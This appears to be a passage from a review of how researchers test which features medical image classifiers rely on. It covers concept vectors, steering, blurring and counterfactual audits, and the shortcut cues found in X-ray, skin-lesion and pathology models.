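Many findings are matters of degree, such as how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, which pathologists consider when grading breast cancer. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) replaced the yes-or-no probe with a linear regression that predicts a measurement from the activations. Its weights give the direction in which the measurement increases. They tested a network that was 92% accurate at telling tumour from normal tissue in microscope images, and fitted the regressions on 300 other patches with hand-outlined nuclei.

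They also proposed an alternative to the TCAV score, the bidirectional score, which takes the sign and spread of the sensitivities into account:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\text{mean of } S(x)}{\text{standard deviation of } S(x)}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains on new images. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest, so the scores run from −1 to 1.

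| Measurement of the nuclei | $R^2$ in the deepest layer tested | TCAV score for tumour | Bidirectional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast of the texture | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of the texture | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.64 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The regression recovers area almost as well as it recovers correlation, but the bidirectional score for area is only a tenth as large. Graziani and colleagues stress that a good fit is not itself linked to the prediction, and area is an example. Pathologists treat enlarged nuclei as a sign of cancer, but a system that gave "enlarged nuclei" as its reason would be citing a measurement that this network encodes but apparently hardly uses.

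The two scores for area also point in different directions. Moving along the area vector raises the tumour score in only 34% of images, but the average sensitivity is positive. Both can be true if the increases are larger than the decreases. For example, if 34 images out of 100 have a sensitivity of 3 and the other 66 have −1, the average is 0.36. Whether larger nuclei count for or against a tumour would then depend on the image, so no single statement about area would be right for all of them.

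Because the bidirectional score divides by the standard deviation, it depends more on how consistent an effect is than on how large it is. A measurement that changes the classifier's output by 0.001 in every image, give or take 0.0001, gets a ratio of 10, while one that changes it by 1, give or take 1, gets a ratio of 1. The −1 for correlation may therefore reflect a small but very consistent effect.

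Graziani and colleagues write that they used the tumour images to fine-tune the network's decision layer. If the earlier layers kept the weights they had learned from ordinary photographs, the information about nuclei didn't come from training on diagnoses. The example would still show that a network can encode something without using it much, but it would be evidence against the 2018 explanation of where findings come from.

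### Checking sensitivity against known effects

Nobody knows which features a medical network uses, so it is hard to judge whether sensitivity is a good measure of use. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, avoided this problem by using artificial images. They trained OpenFlamingo, a small open model that accepts images and text, to classify pictures of simple shapes. In each training set they varied how strongly features such as colour or shape predicted the label. They could then change one feature in the test pictures and measure its true effect on the model's answer.

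Their method, Visual Concept Ranking, extends TCAV to tens of thousands of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words:

- A separate model trained to match images with text scores how well each word fits each picture.
- A linear regression predicts those scores from the activations of the model under study, which gives a concept vector for each word.
- The method averages the sensitivity of the model's answer, such as the probability of the word "malignant", along each vector.
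- It repeats the process on resampled sets of pictures and keeps the concepts whose average differs significantly from zero.

Across all conditions, the correlation between sensitivity and the true effect was 0.53, so sensitivity accounted for about 28% of the variation in the true effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two pairs, which concerned position in the picture (left or right, top or bottom). This failure is relevant to hip fractures because displacement is the position of one piece of bone relative to another, but it may not carry over because the experiment tested position within the whole picture.

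Sensitivity did much better than correlation when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. In one experiment, a feature was associated with the opposite label in training but with the label itself in the test pictures, so its true effect on the model's answer was negative. Sensitivity had the right sign in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only compared the pictures with the model's answers, because that method picked up the pattern in the test pictures. Hospitals differ in this way, so the result is a good reason to look inside a medical classifier instead of only correlating its answers with findings.

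The significance test is less convincing because it treats the resampled runs as if they were independent data, so a researcher can make almost any effect significant by adding runs. Janizek and colleagues treat the ranking as a source of hypotheses, which is safer. For skin lesions, they report confirming such hypotheses by editing the images by hand. The method requires access to the model's gradients, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models that return only answers.

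### Erasing and steering

Researchers can also change the activations and let the network finish its calculation. With a concept vector $v$ of length 1, the simplest way to erase a finding is to remove the part of the activations that lies along $v$. To steer, they add a multiple of $v$ instead:

$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

If $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, erasing gives $(0, 1)$ and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 1)$. If the diagnosis depends on the finding, these edits should change it. Unlike a sensitivity, the resulting change reflects the effect of large steps, including everything the later layers do with them.

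Even if erasing a finding's vector changes the diagnosis, that doesn't prove the classifier uses the finding. Mall and colleagues measured the angles between concept vectors in Harrison.Rad 1.5, the report-trained radiology model mentioned earlier, and the vectors for "fracture" and "displaced fracture" have a cosine of 0.74. Erasing "displaced fracture" would therefore also shorten the "fracture" vector to about two-thirds of its length, so the model might report fewer fractures even if it didn't use displacement. An unchanged diagnosis doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the finding either, because the network may also encode the finding in another direction.

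In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) erased groups of features from Mammo-CLIP, the report-trained mammogram model that Salahuddin and colleagues also examined. He trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the 2,048 activations for each image region as 16,384 features. He ranked the features twice, by their average activation in images with a finding and in images without it. Then he either zeroed the top features from both rankings or kept only those, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of the classifier on them.

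Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered AUC by less than 0.03, so the autoencoder preserved most of what the classifiers needed. Keeping only about ten features per group nearly restored the full AUC in several cases, and zeroing more than ten made it fall sharply. A few features therefore carry most of the information behind the answer. The fall after zeroing is weaker evidence, because Nakka chose the most active features, and removing the most active part of any layer is likely to hurt performance. He doesn't report the effect of zeroing randomly chosen features that are equally active.

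Some of the top features matched the finding, and others responded to the image background. One background feature was about equally active in images with and without suspicious calcifications, which Nakka takes as evidence that the classifier relies partly on irrelevant features. But a feature that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC. Zeroing that feature alone would have been a better test.

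Nakka also compared the classifier before and after further training on whole-image labels. After this training, the top features overlapped more with the areas radiologists had outlined, although the labels contained no locations. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the average for the top ten features rose from about 0.03 to 0.17 for masses and from 0.03 to 0.11 for calcifications. This supports the idea that training on labels sharpens the relevant features. Part of the gain may come from the autoencoder, because Nakka fitted it to activations from the further-trained network and then reused it for the earlier one.

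The labels in this study are the findings themselves. The study shows that a network's prediction of whether a suspicious calcification is present depends on a few features, some of which respond to calcifications. The 2018 claim is about diagnoses, and the study doesn't show that a diagnosis of cancer depends on these features.

### When adding a finding makes the word less likely

Mall and colleagues write that "decoding alone does not establish that the model uses that concept". Linear readers recovered 17 chest findings from their model with a mean AUC of 0.873, and 24 bone and joint findings with a mean of 0.895. The steering test that gave different results for comminution and displacement covered all 41 findings.

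For 8 of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 others, the score for the finding's name rose when the researchers added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. In 21 of the remaining 22 cases, including displaced fracture, adding the vector at normal strength lowered the score as well. A few examples show how little the accuracy of the reader reveals about the result:

| Finding | AUC of the linear reader | Change in score when subtracted | Change in score when added |
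|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tissue swelling | 0.907 | −10.07 | +11.41 |
| Comminuted fracture | 0.951 | −6.22 | +4.47 |
| Fracture of any kind | 0.800 | −8.86 | +1.54 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 |
| Bone cyst | 0.985 | −4.40 | −7.39 |

The reader for "bone cyst" is nearly perfect, yet adding its vector suppresses the words "bone cyst" more than subtracting it does. "Fracture" has the least accurate reader in the group and responds in both directions. Across the bone and joint findings, those that responded in both directions had slightly less accurate readers on average than those that didn't (0.871 against 0.916). Among the chest findings, those that responded in both directions had more accurate readers (0.931 against 0.820).

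Disruption of the network could explain the result on displaced fracture, and it may explain many of the other failures too. At normal strength the added vector is as long as a typical activation, and the researchers added it at every position in the text. If a change that large disrupts the model, the fall in all 41 scores after subtraction is very weak evidence that the classifier uses the findings. A rise is harder to explain by disruption, so the 19 findings that responded in both directions are better evidence. Mall and colleagues don't report the effect of adding random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of each change came from disruption.

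Even the 19 successes concern only the model's choice of words, which it learned from reports. Adding "comminuted" made the model more likely to use that word, but the test doesn't show whether it would also change a diagnosis that should depend on comminution.

### Blurring the picture for radiologists and networks

Researchers can also test which features a classifier uses by changing the image. This requires no concept vectors, and people can take the same test. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and gave them to both radiologists and networks. If blurring worsens the performance of one group but not the other, the two probably rely on different features.

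Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at one of nine blur levels chosen at random, ranging from no blur to enough to suppress detail finer than about 4 mm. Five networks processed every exam at every level. Their design is among those that Makino and colleagues describe as performing at human level, so this is a fairer test of the 2018 claim than most. The networks learned from labels for benign and malignant findings, and some of their weights came from earlier training on radiologists' BI-RADS ratings.

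Because each radiologist saw only a ninth of the combinations, the researchers needed a statistical model to separate the effect of blurring from everything else. The probability that reader $r$ calls breast $n$ malignant at blur level $s$ is

$$\sigma\left(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $b_g$ is the tendency for lesions of type $g$, $\mu_n$ is specific to the breast, $\nu_{r,g}$ accounts for the reader's habits, and $\gamma_{s,g}$ is the effect of blurring. If the other terms add up to 1, the probability is 73%, and a blur with $\gamma = -1$ reduces it to 50%. The researchers also measured how far apart the predictions were for breasts with and without cancer, since a reader can lose confidence and still distinguish the two.

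Blurring microcalcifications made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate, so the test doesn't show whether they use different features for microcalcifications. Blurring soft tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and architectural distortion) worsened the networks' performance but had almost no effect on the radiologists'. Makino and colleagues conclude that the networks use fine detail in these lesions that radiologists ignore.

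Pooling the lesions would have hidden this difference. Across all cancers, blurring reduced the network's and the radiologists' performance to a similar degree, because the radiologists' losses on microcalcifications masked their stability on soft tissue lesions. A single measure of agreement between a network and human experts can hide such a difference.

The networks may also have struggled because they had never been trained on blurred mammograms. To test this, the researchers trained new networks on images blurred to the same degree as the test images. For microcalcifications, the drop in performance shrank slightly but remained, especially with heavy blurring, so the networks need information in the fine detail. For soft tissue lesions, the retrained networks separated cancers from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. Networks therefore don't need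 fine detail for those lesions and can learn features that survive blurring, as the radiologists' apparently do, although the original networks relied on more fragile ones.

This result also weakens the conclusion that the original networks used fine detail as evidence. If blurring harmed their performance mainly because the blurred images differed from their training images, it may have disturbed their activations in general without removing anything they relied on. Either way, blurring changed the networks' answers while hardly affecting the radiologists.

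In a further experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. Makino and colleagues then blurred the images only inside those regions, only outside them, or everywhere. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside hurt it less. An explanation such as "irregular mass in the upper breast" would therefore leave out part of what determined the score. But the outside is usually much larger than the marked regions, so it would have been fairer to compare them with an area of equal size elsewhere in the breast.

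The sample is also small, with only 30 cases that had malignant soft tissue lesions and about 33 readings by radiologists per blur level. With so few readings, a fall in detection from 70% to 60% could easily go unnoticed. Blurring may therefore have had a modest effect on radiologists rather than "almost no effect", although the networks' greater sensitivity to blurring also appeared in a second network design.

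### Editing images until the answer changes

Blurring removes every kind of fine detail at once. A counterfactual image is a more specific test, because a second network edits the original just enough to change the classifier's answer while keeping the image realistic. If the edited lesion is paler and the answer changes from "malignant" to "benign", the classifier probably relies on pigmentation.

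In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers in this way in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. One reproduced a well-known academic classifier whose developers had said it performed at the level of dermatologists. Two were smartphone apps, one was an earlier version of a product approved in Europe, and one imitated the winner of a competition. For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on a collection of magnified photographs and another on a collection of ordinary ones, making ten generators in all. They adjusted the training so that the generators would alter only attributes that pushed the classifier's answer in the intended direction.

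A generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and recorded every attribute that differed.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers and appeared in most pairs. It usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The one exception was a classifier tested on magnified photographs, a type of image absent from its training data. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours, an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil. This evidence agrees with the results of Lucieri and colleagues and doesn't depend on concept vectors, so their conclusion that such networks use some dermatological findings is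 probably broadly right.

The dermatologists also recorded changes in the skin around the lesion that no list of clinical findings would have included, such as brown spots, hair, the texture of skin grooves and an overall pink tint. Some of these changes pushed one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant". Lucieri and colleagues couldn't have discovered such features, because they tested only findings that dermatologists had already labelled.

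How often an attribute differed is only a rough guide to how much it matters. Colour may be easier for generators to change than structure, and dermatologists will notice some changes more readily than others. Several attributes also tend to change together in one image. DeGrave and colleagues therefore checked the pink tint separately, using ordinary software to shift only the colours of 20,260 photographs. Pinker images shifted the reproduced academic classifier's output towards benign and one app's output towards malignant, as the edited images had suggested. Both classifiers therefore depend on colour balance, which can vary with the lighting or the camera. The researchers had no comparable way to add or remove a pigment network alone, so the evidence is weaker for the findings that doctors would cite.

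DeGrave and colleagues found that none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on the one collection that none had seen in training. The audit is therefore weak evidence about networks that match experts, which might rely less on background colour. Still, better accuracy might not bring a classifier closer to dermatologists. When the dermatologists judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma, they agreed most often with one of the smartphone apps, although other classifiers in the audit were more accurate.

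## What else can expert-level accuracy rest on?

Some of the cues that changed the skin-lesion classifiers' answers, such as a pink tint or the texture of the surrounding skin, aren't on any dermatologist's list of findings. Such a cue may be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the data at hand but isn't a sign of the disease, or it may be a real sign that doctors have never named. Either kind can make a classifier accurate without the findings a doctor would cite.

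### A fracture classifier that ignored the fracture

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues looked for shortcuts in a hip-fracture classifier. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had records of five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) and 14 details of how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

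Most of these details are related to fractures. An elderly patient who has just fallen is more likely to have a broken hip than a young one with a sore hip, and the doctor is more likely to want the X-ray quickly. A model given only the hospital details predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image classifier. The X-rays also contained information about the hospital details. A separate model using the same image features could tell priority orders from others with an AUC of 0.79, about as well as the classifier could tell broken hips from intact ones.

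To find out where the 0.78 came from, the researchers tested the same classifier on a different set of patients. They used a method called matching, which pairs each fracture with an X-ray of an intact hip whose records are as similar as possible. Suppose that 80% of fractures but only 20% of intact hips come from the emergency department's scanner. A classifier that detects only the scanner has an AUC of 0.80, because out of all possible pairs of a fracture and an intact hip, it ranks 64% correctly and ties on another 32%, which count half. After matching, 80% of the intact hips come from that scanner too, and the AUC falls to 0.50. A classifier that relies on the fracture line does equally well before and after matching.

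Each of the test sets below contained the same 207 fractures and about as many intact hips.

| How the intact hips were chosen | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched for all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient traits and hospital details | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier may have done no better than chance. A developer who matched only for age and sex would not have noticed a problem. The drop to 0.67 isn't due only to patient traits, because matching for pain and falls unintentionally evened out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners.

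Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the classifier predicted fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables. The results support this, but the study's design gave the classifier little chance of detecting fractures directly. Its encoder was a frozen network trained on everyday photographs, and each X-ray was input at 299 by 299 pixels. The researchers compressed the encoder's 2,048 features into ten numbers and fitted a simple formula to those. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fine fracture line would hardly affect numbers that vary mostly with the scanner.

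The training set also had only 572 fractures. A program had inferred the labels from radiologists' notes, and it counted a fracture anywhere in the picture. The experiment shows that a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.78 without detecting fractures, but that is far below expert level. It doesn't show that a network trained in full on good labels would do the same.

A classifier like this can also mislead a doctor who treats its score as independent evidence. Suppose a recent fall multiplies the odds of a fracture by four, and the doctor already knows about the fall. If the classifier has picked up the fall from the circumstances of the X-ray, the doctor may count it again when using the score, and so multiply the original odds by sixteen instead of four. In a simulation of this mistake, combining the classifier's score with the patient traits as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84,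 while a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

### Why the Adelaide detector passed the same test

The team, which included Gale and Oakden-Rayner, repeated the test on the Adelaide hip-fracture detector from the 2018 experiment. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients. This is the strongest evidence so far that the detector's accuracy comes from the bone. But the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the detector could still have used an unrecorded variable as a shortcut.

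Badgeley and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and to how the two groups built their models. Gale and colleagues had about twice as many training images, with a fracture rate four times as high. All their patients came from emergency departments, so their model couldn't use the department to predict fractures. They also used a first network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it. Cropping removed the edges of the X-ray, where cues unrelated to the patient's body often appear, and gave the detector a much more detailed image of the joint.

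High accuracy can be evidence against a shortcut, because a classifier that relies only on a shortcut can't be more accurate than the shortcut allows. At Mount Sinai, the hospital details alone gave an AUC of 0.89, and a model with the image and all the patient and hospital variables reached 0.91. If the Adelaide records were about as informative, no detector could have reached 0.994 from them alone. An AUC of 0.78, however, could have come entirely from shortcuts.

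This reasoning works only for cues that someone has measured. It also doesn't show that the detector uses the findings in a radiologist's report, since the later audit suggested that it relies heavily on one edge of the bone. And it does little to rule out shortcuts where experts are not very accurate, because even a mediocre shortcut can match them.

### Skin-cancer networks that never saw the lesion

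Diagnosing melanoma from a photograph is hard even for specialists. In one benchmark, 157 German dermatologists judged 100 magnified photographs of skin lesions and had an AUC of 0.67. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks that exceeded this figure on images with the lesion hidden.

They used two collections on which much of the research in this field depends. One was a teaching atlas (872 images after selection) and the other a set of 2,594 images from the larger ISIC Archive. They trained and tested networks on four versions of each image:

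- the complete image;
- the image with the lesion blacked out, so that its outline remained;
- the image with a black box over the lesion, which hid the outline but still showed roughly how big the lesion was;
- the image with a box of at least 250 by 250 pixels, which covered about 70% of the picture.

The AUC fell as the researchers hid more of each image, but stayed above 0.67 even with the largest box. Networks trained on entirely black images scored 0.50, the expected chance level.

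The comparison with dermatologists is weaker than it sounds, because the dermatologists judged different images. The atlas images appear to be much easier, since a standard checklist that adds up points for findings such as an irregular pigment network reached an AUC of 0.917 on them. More importantly, the networks did far better than chance on pictures without a visible lesion.

Bissoto and colleagues suspect artefacts such as ink marks, rulers, gel bubbles and dark corners, but they didn't establish which ones the networks used. Some of the remaining information may have been medical. The researchers used a larger box when a lesion didn't fit the standard one, so the size of the biggest lesions was still visible. The surrounding skin may also indicate the patient's age, which dermatologists consider.

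Networks trained on the archive and tested on the atlas did worse overall, but they still performed surprisingly well with the lesion hidden. Testing at another site, the usual way to expose a shortcut, therefore didn't work here. The two collections may share the same artefacts.

The results also bear on the argument that a network must learn the findings to match experts on hard cases. On the lesions that the atlas grades as hardest to diagnose, the networks did better than chance, but hiding the lesion made almost no difference to their performance. Apparently, they had not learned the signs needed to diagnose those lesions and relied on other information in the images. This doesn't refute the argument, because the networks did poorly on the hard cases rather than matching experts. They also had only about 600 training images from the atlas.

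In a second experiment, the researchers also gave the networks maps that marked where each of five findings, such as streaks and globules, appeared in the lesion. Accuracy didn't improve. On its own, that result fits the 2018 claim, since the maps wouldn't help a network that had already learned the findings. But networks given only the marked regions did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. Part of the reason may be that some lesions had no marked findings, so their images showed little except the lesion's outline.

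Each of these networks was trained and tested on the same kind of masked image. The experiment therefore shows that the background contains enough information to predict the label, but not that a network given the whole image would use that information.

### Diagnosing the lungs without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) addressed this gap in *Mask of truth* by training networks on complete chest X-rays and hiding parts of each image only during testing. The 93,203 images came from PadChest, a public collection from a Spanish hospital. The results below are for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

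| What the test image showed | AUC for effusion |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a box around the lungs | 0.91 |

The network did well on images with the lungs removed and no better than chance on images of the lungs alone. However, the fluid in an effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a mask that follows the outline of the lung can leave the fluid in the "lungs removed" image and cut it out of the "lungs only" image. The network may therefore have been using the relevant area. The shape of the hole left by removing the lung also reveals the lung's shape, which the fluid changes.

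Pneumonia is a better test because it is an infection inside the lungs. When Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks on X-rays with a black box over both lungs, the AUC for pneumonia was still 0.74. The rest of the image must contain something correlated with pneumonia in this hospital. It could be the patient's position, since the sickest patients are often X-rayed lying down, but the study doesn't identify the cue.

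These cues did not transfer well. On X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an American collection, the networks trained with the lungs boxed out had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions in the study. Networks trained on complete images did better, but only reached 0.56 to 0.72. This suggests that much of their accuracy also depended on features specific to the Spanish hospital's images, although differences in how the two collections label diseases could explain some of the drop.

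The same study found much less of a problem in photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks had an AUC of 0.68 on complete photographs, 0.44 with a box over the disc and 0.78 with only the disc visible. How far a network can rely on shortcuts therefore depends on the dataset. The 0.78 may still partly reflect the size of the disc, which the mask makes obvious and which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

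### Drains, wires and scanners

The best-documented shortcut in chest X-rays is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A network that recognises the drain identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, but the patients without a drain are the ones who most need the diagnosis. In the study that introduced the audit method later used on the hip detector, a network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one.

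Large general-purpose models can have similar problems. Janizek and colleagues prompted one to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and ranked the concepts that influenced its answers. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. This equipment shows that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

Shortcuts may also form at different depths in a network, which matters when choosing which layer to read findings from. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained pairs of networks on chest X-rays, one on the original images and the other on images in which every case of the disease also carried an artificial cue. They then attached a linear probe to each of several layers and measured how confident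 its predictions were. The probes became overconfident in the earliest layers when the cue was faint noise across the whole image, but only in later layers when it was a small local mark. This is probably because a network needs very little processing to detect noise.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts. They froze the image encoder of MedCLIP, a report-trained model, and trained 17 linear probes at successive depths to detect disease. For collapsed lung, the probes' confidence stayed low in the American collection until it rose from the 13th of the network's 16 blocks, while in PadChest it jumped at the third. The researchers suggest that the late rise reflects drains, which are local, and that the early jump resembles a response to noise from a particular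 scanner. One make of scanner had produced 219 of the 248 X-rays showing collapsed lung in the PadChest training set.

The evidence that the probe relied on drains is weak. Confidence rose late for patients without a drain too, and the edge of a collapsed lung is a local sign that takes many stages of processing to detect. The AUCs are also evidence against a strong shortcut. They were 0.840 among images with drains, 0.812 among images without and 0.839 overall. Testing each group separately works like matching, because the presence of a drain can't help rank patients within a group. If the probe had relied mainly on drains, both group AUCs should have been much lower than the overall AUC.

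Errors in the drain labels could have hidden such a drop. For patients without a collapsed lung, another network produced the labels, and it marked 46% of the images as containing a drain. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". The scanner result is also uncertain. The test set contained only four collapsed lungs from the less common source, and that scanner's images have a letter "R" that could serve as a local cue. The researchers say they can't tell from the plots which kind of shortcut is involved.

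Still, the experiment points to a risk in adding explanations to a finished network. The MedCLIP encoder was frozen, so the probes must have learned any shortcut for these labels from features the encoder already had. A probe for a finding could do the same. If most of the displaced fractures in a training set came from one scanner, a probe for "displaced" could learn to recognise the scanner, even if the underlying detector doesn't use that information.

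A shortcut can also be a medical sign that belongs to a different disease. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real chest X-rays to add or change a condition. Tests with the edited images suggest that networks trained to detect many conditions at once use one condition as evidence for another that often accompanies it. For example, a network might raise its score for fluid around the lungs because the heart is enlarged. A probe of such a network would find a medically meaningful feature that the diagnosis depends on, but that feature would be a poor reason for the diagnosis. Training on both the edited and original images reduced this reliance and improved accuracy, including on outside collections, so the networks didn't need these shortcuts to perform well.

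### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Besides using information that has little to do with the disease, a network can detect real damage that doctors have no term for. Arthritis of the knee may be an example. Doctors grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using visible signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space. The grade is a poor guide to pain. In a large American study of patients with arthritis or a high risk of it, the grade explained about 10% of the variation in reported pain.

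Researchers trained a network on 25,049 X-rays from that study to predict the reported pain instead of the grade. Its score still explained only 16% of the variation in pain among 1,295 new patients, but it explained much more of the gap between Black patients and others. Black patients reported more pain, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Some of the pain that doctors might have attributed to stress or circumstances therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee.

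The network could have reached a similar result through a shortcut, such as recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain accordingly. The researchers checked for this, but the score still predicted pain within racial groups, and did so better than the grade. They also found no sign that the score depended on which clinic took the X-ray. It kept its advantage when they reduced it to five levels, like the grade, so the network hadn't merely learned a finer version of the same scale.

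The researchers couldn't identify what the network had detected. The grade and 18 other features radiologists had recorded, such as cysts and bony spurs, together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. The other 27% could include an unknown sign, a known sign that radiologists measure too coarsely, known signs combined in an unusual way, or error. Heat maps showed which parts of the knee influenced the score, but no one has turned them into a description a radiologist could apply.

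The network is also an imperfect test of what training on outcomes produces, because it was trained to predict the grade and the 18 other features as well as the pain scores. The engineers had therefore supplied the findings it shares with radiologists. Only the unexplained part could have come from the pain scores alone.

### A sign in colon cancer that people could learn to see

In colon cancer, researchers did manage to describe what a network had found. After surgery, pathologists examine thin slices of the tumour under a microscope and record how deeply it has grown into the bowel wall, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and how abnormal its cells look. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that predicts from the same slices which patients will die of the disease. One network, trained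 on outlines drawn by pathologists, located the tumour. A second learned to predict survival from patches of that tissue, without labels for any of the known signs.

The system's AUC for survival over five years was 0.70 on 1,239 patients and 0.69 on a later group of 738. Nine standard clinical features, including the patient's age and the spread of the tumour, did about equally well (0.68 in both groups). Adding the system's score to these features raised the AUC to 0.73 and 0.72, so the score contained predictive information that the features didn't. The nine features explained only 18% of the variation in the system's scores.

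To find out what explained the rest, the researchers used another network, trained to judge how similar two images look, to sort patches of tumour into 200 clusters. They then measured how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each cluster. All 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in the scores in the first group and 80% in the second, while ten of them explained 57% and 61%.

Three pathologists reviewed the ten clusters and described most of them in ordinary terms. Low-risk clusters tended to show low-grade tumour that still formed tubes, as healthy bowel glands do. High-risk clusters tended to show small clumps of more abnormal cells. The 18% therefore understates how much the network relied on familiar signs, because the nine clinical features recorded those signs only crudely or not at all. One low-risk cluster consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly with low-grade tumour.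 If the blur itself lowered the score, the network had learned a shortcut along with the real signs. That cluster's link to the score was not statistically significant in the second group of patients.

Patches in the cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small clumps of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues call this the tumour-adipose feature. The network gave these patches an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches where the tumour had invaded small vessels, a well-known warning sign, averaged 1.03.

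These scores are better evidence of what the network uses than the clusters' correlations with patients' overall risk. The network averages the features of a patient's patches and computes the risk from the average. If that last step is a weighted sum, as is usual in this kind of survival model, the patient's score is the average of the patch scores. If a patient has 16 patches that each score −0.57, as typical low-risk ones do, replacing two of them with tumour-adipose patches raises the patient's score to about −0.15. The calculation doesn't show which part of a patch matters, so the network might respond to the clumps of cells, the fat or their contact.

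The amount of the feature in a patient's slides also predicted survival without the network's score, with an AUC of 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, close to the performance of the whole system. A program had measured those amounts, so the researchers also tested whether people could recognise the feature. Two pathologists and three other participants looked at 200 patches and said which ones showed it. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the others between 90.0% and 95.5%. The non-pathologists did at least as well, so the task seems to depend more on visual skill than on medical training.

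But recognising a patch is only part of a pathologist's task. Pathologists also need rules for how much of a clinical sign must be present for it to count. Wulczyn and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested whether pathologists' own estimates for whole patients predict survival.

### How new was the sign?

The tumour-adipose feature may partly reflect how deeply the cancer has grown, which pathologists already record as the T category. Fat lies mostly outside the muscular wall of the bowel, so tumour next to fat often means that the cancer has grown through the wall. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the feature still predicted survival among patients whose tumours all had the same T category (T3). Wulczyn and colleagues also point out that the feature resembles a known pattern in which the edge of a tumour spreads irregularly into the surrounding tissue, so it may be a more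 specific version of something pathologists had partly described.

Later work found related signs. In 2023, *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reported that the feature most strongly linked to spread to the lymph nodes consisted of inflammatory cells and fat, with occasional tumour cells. Other researchers had independently found "inflamed adipose tissue" to be highly predictive in earlier-stage tumours. By 2024, when Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues published *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, pathologists had a name they could use for the sign, "tumour-adipocyte interaction" (adipocytes are fat cells).

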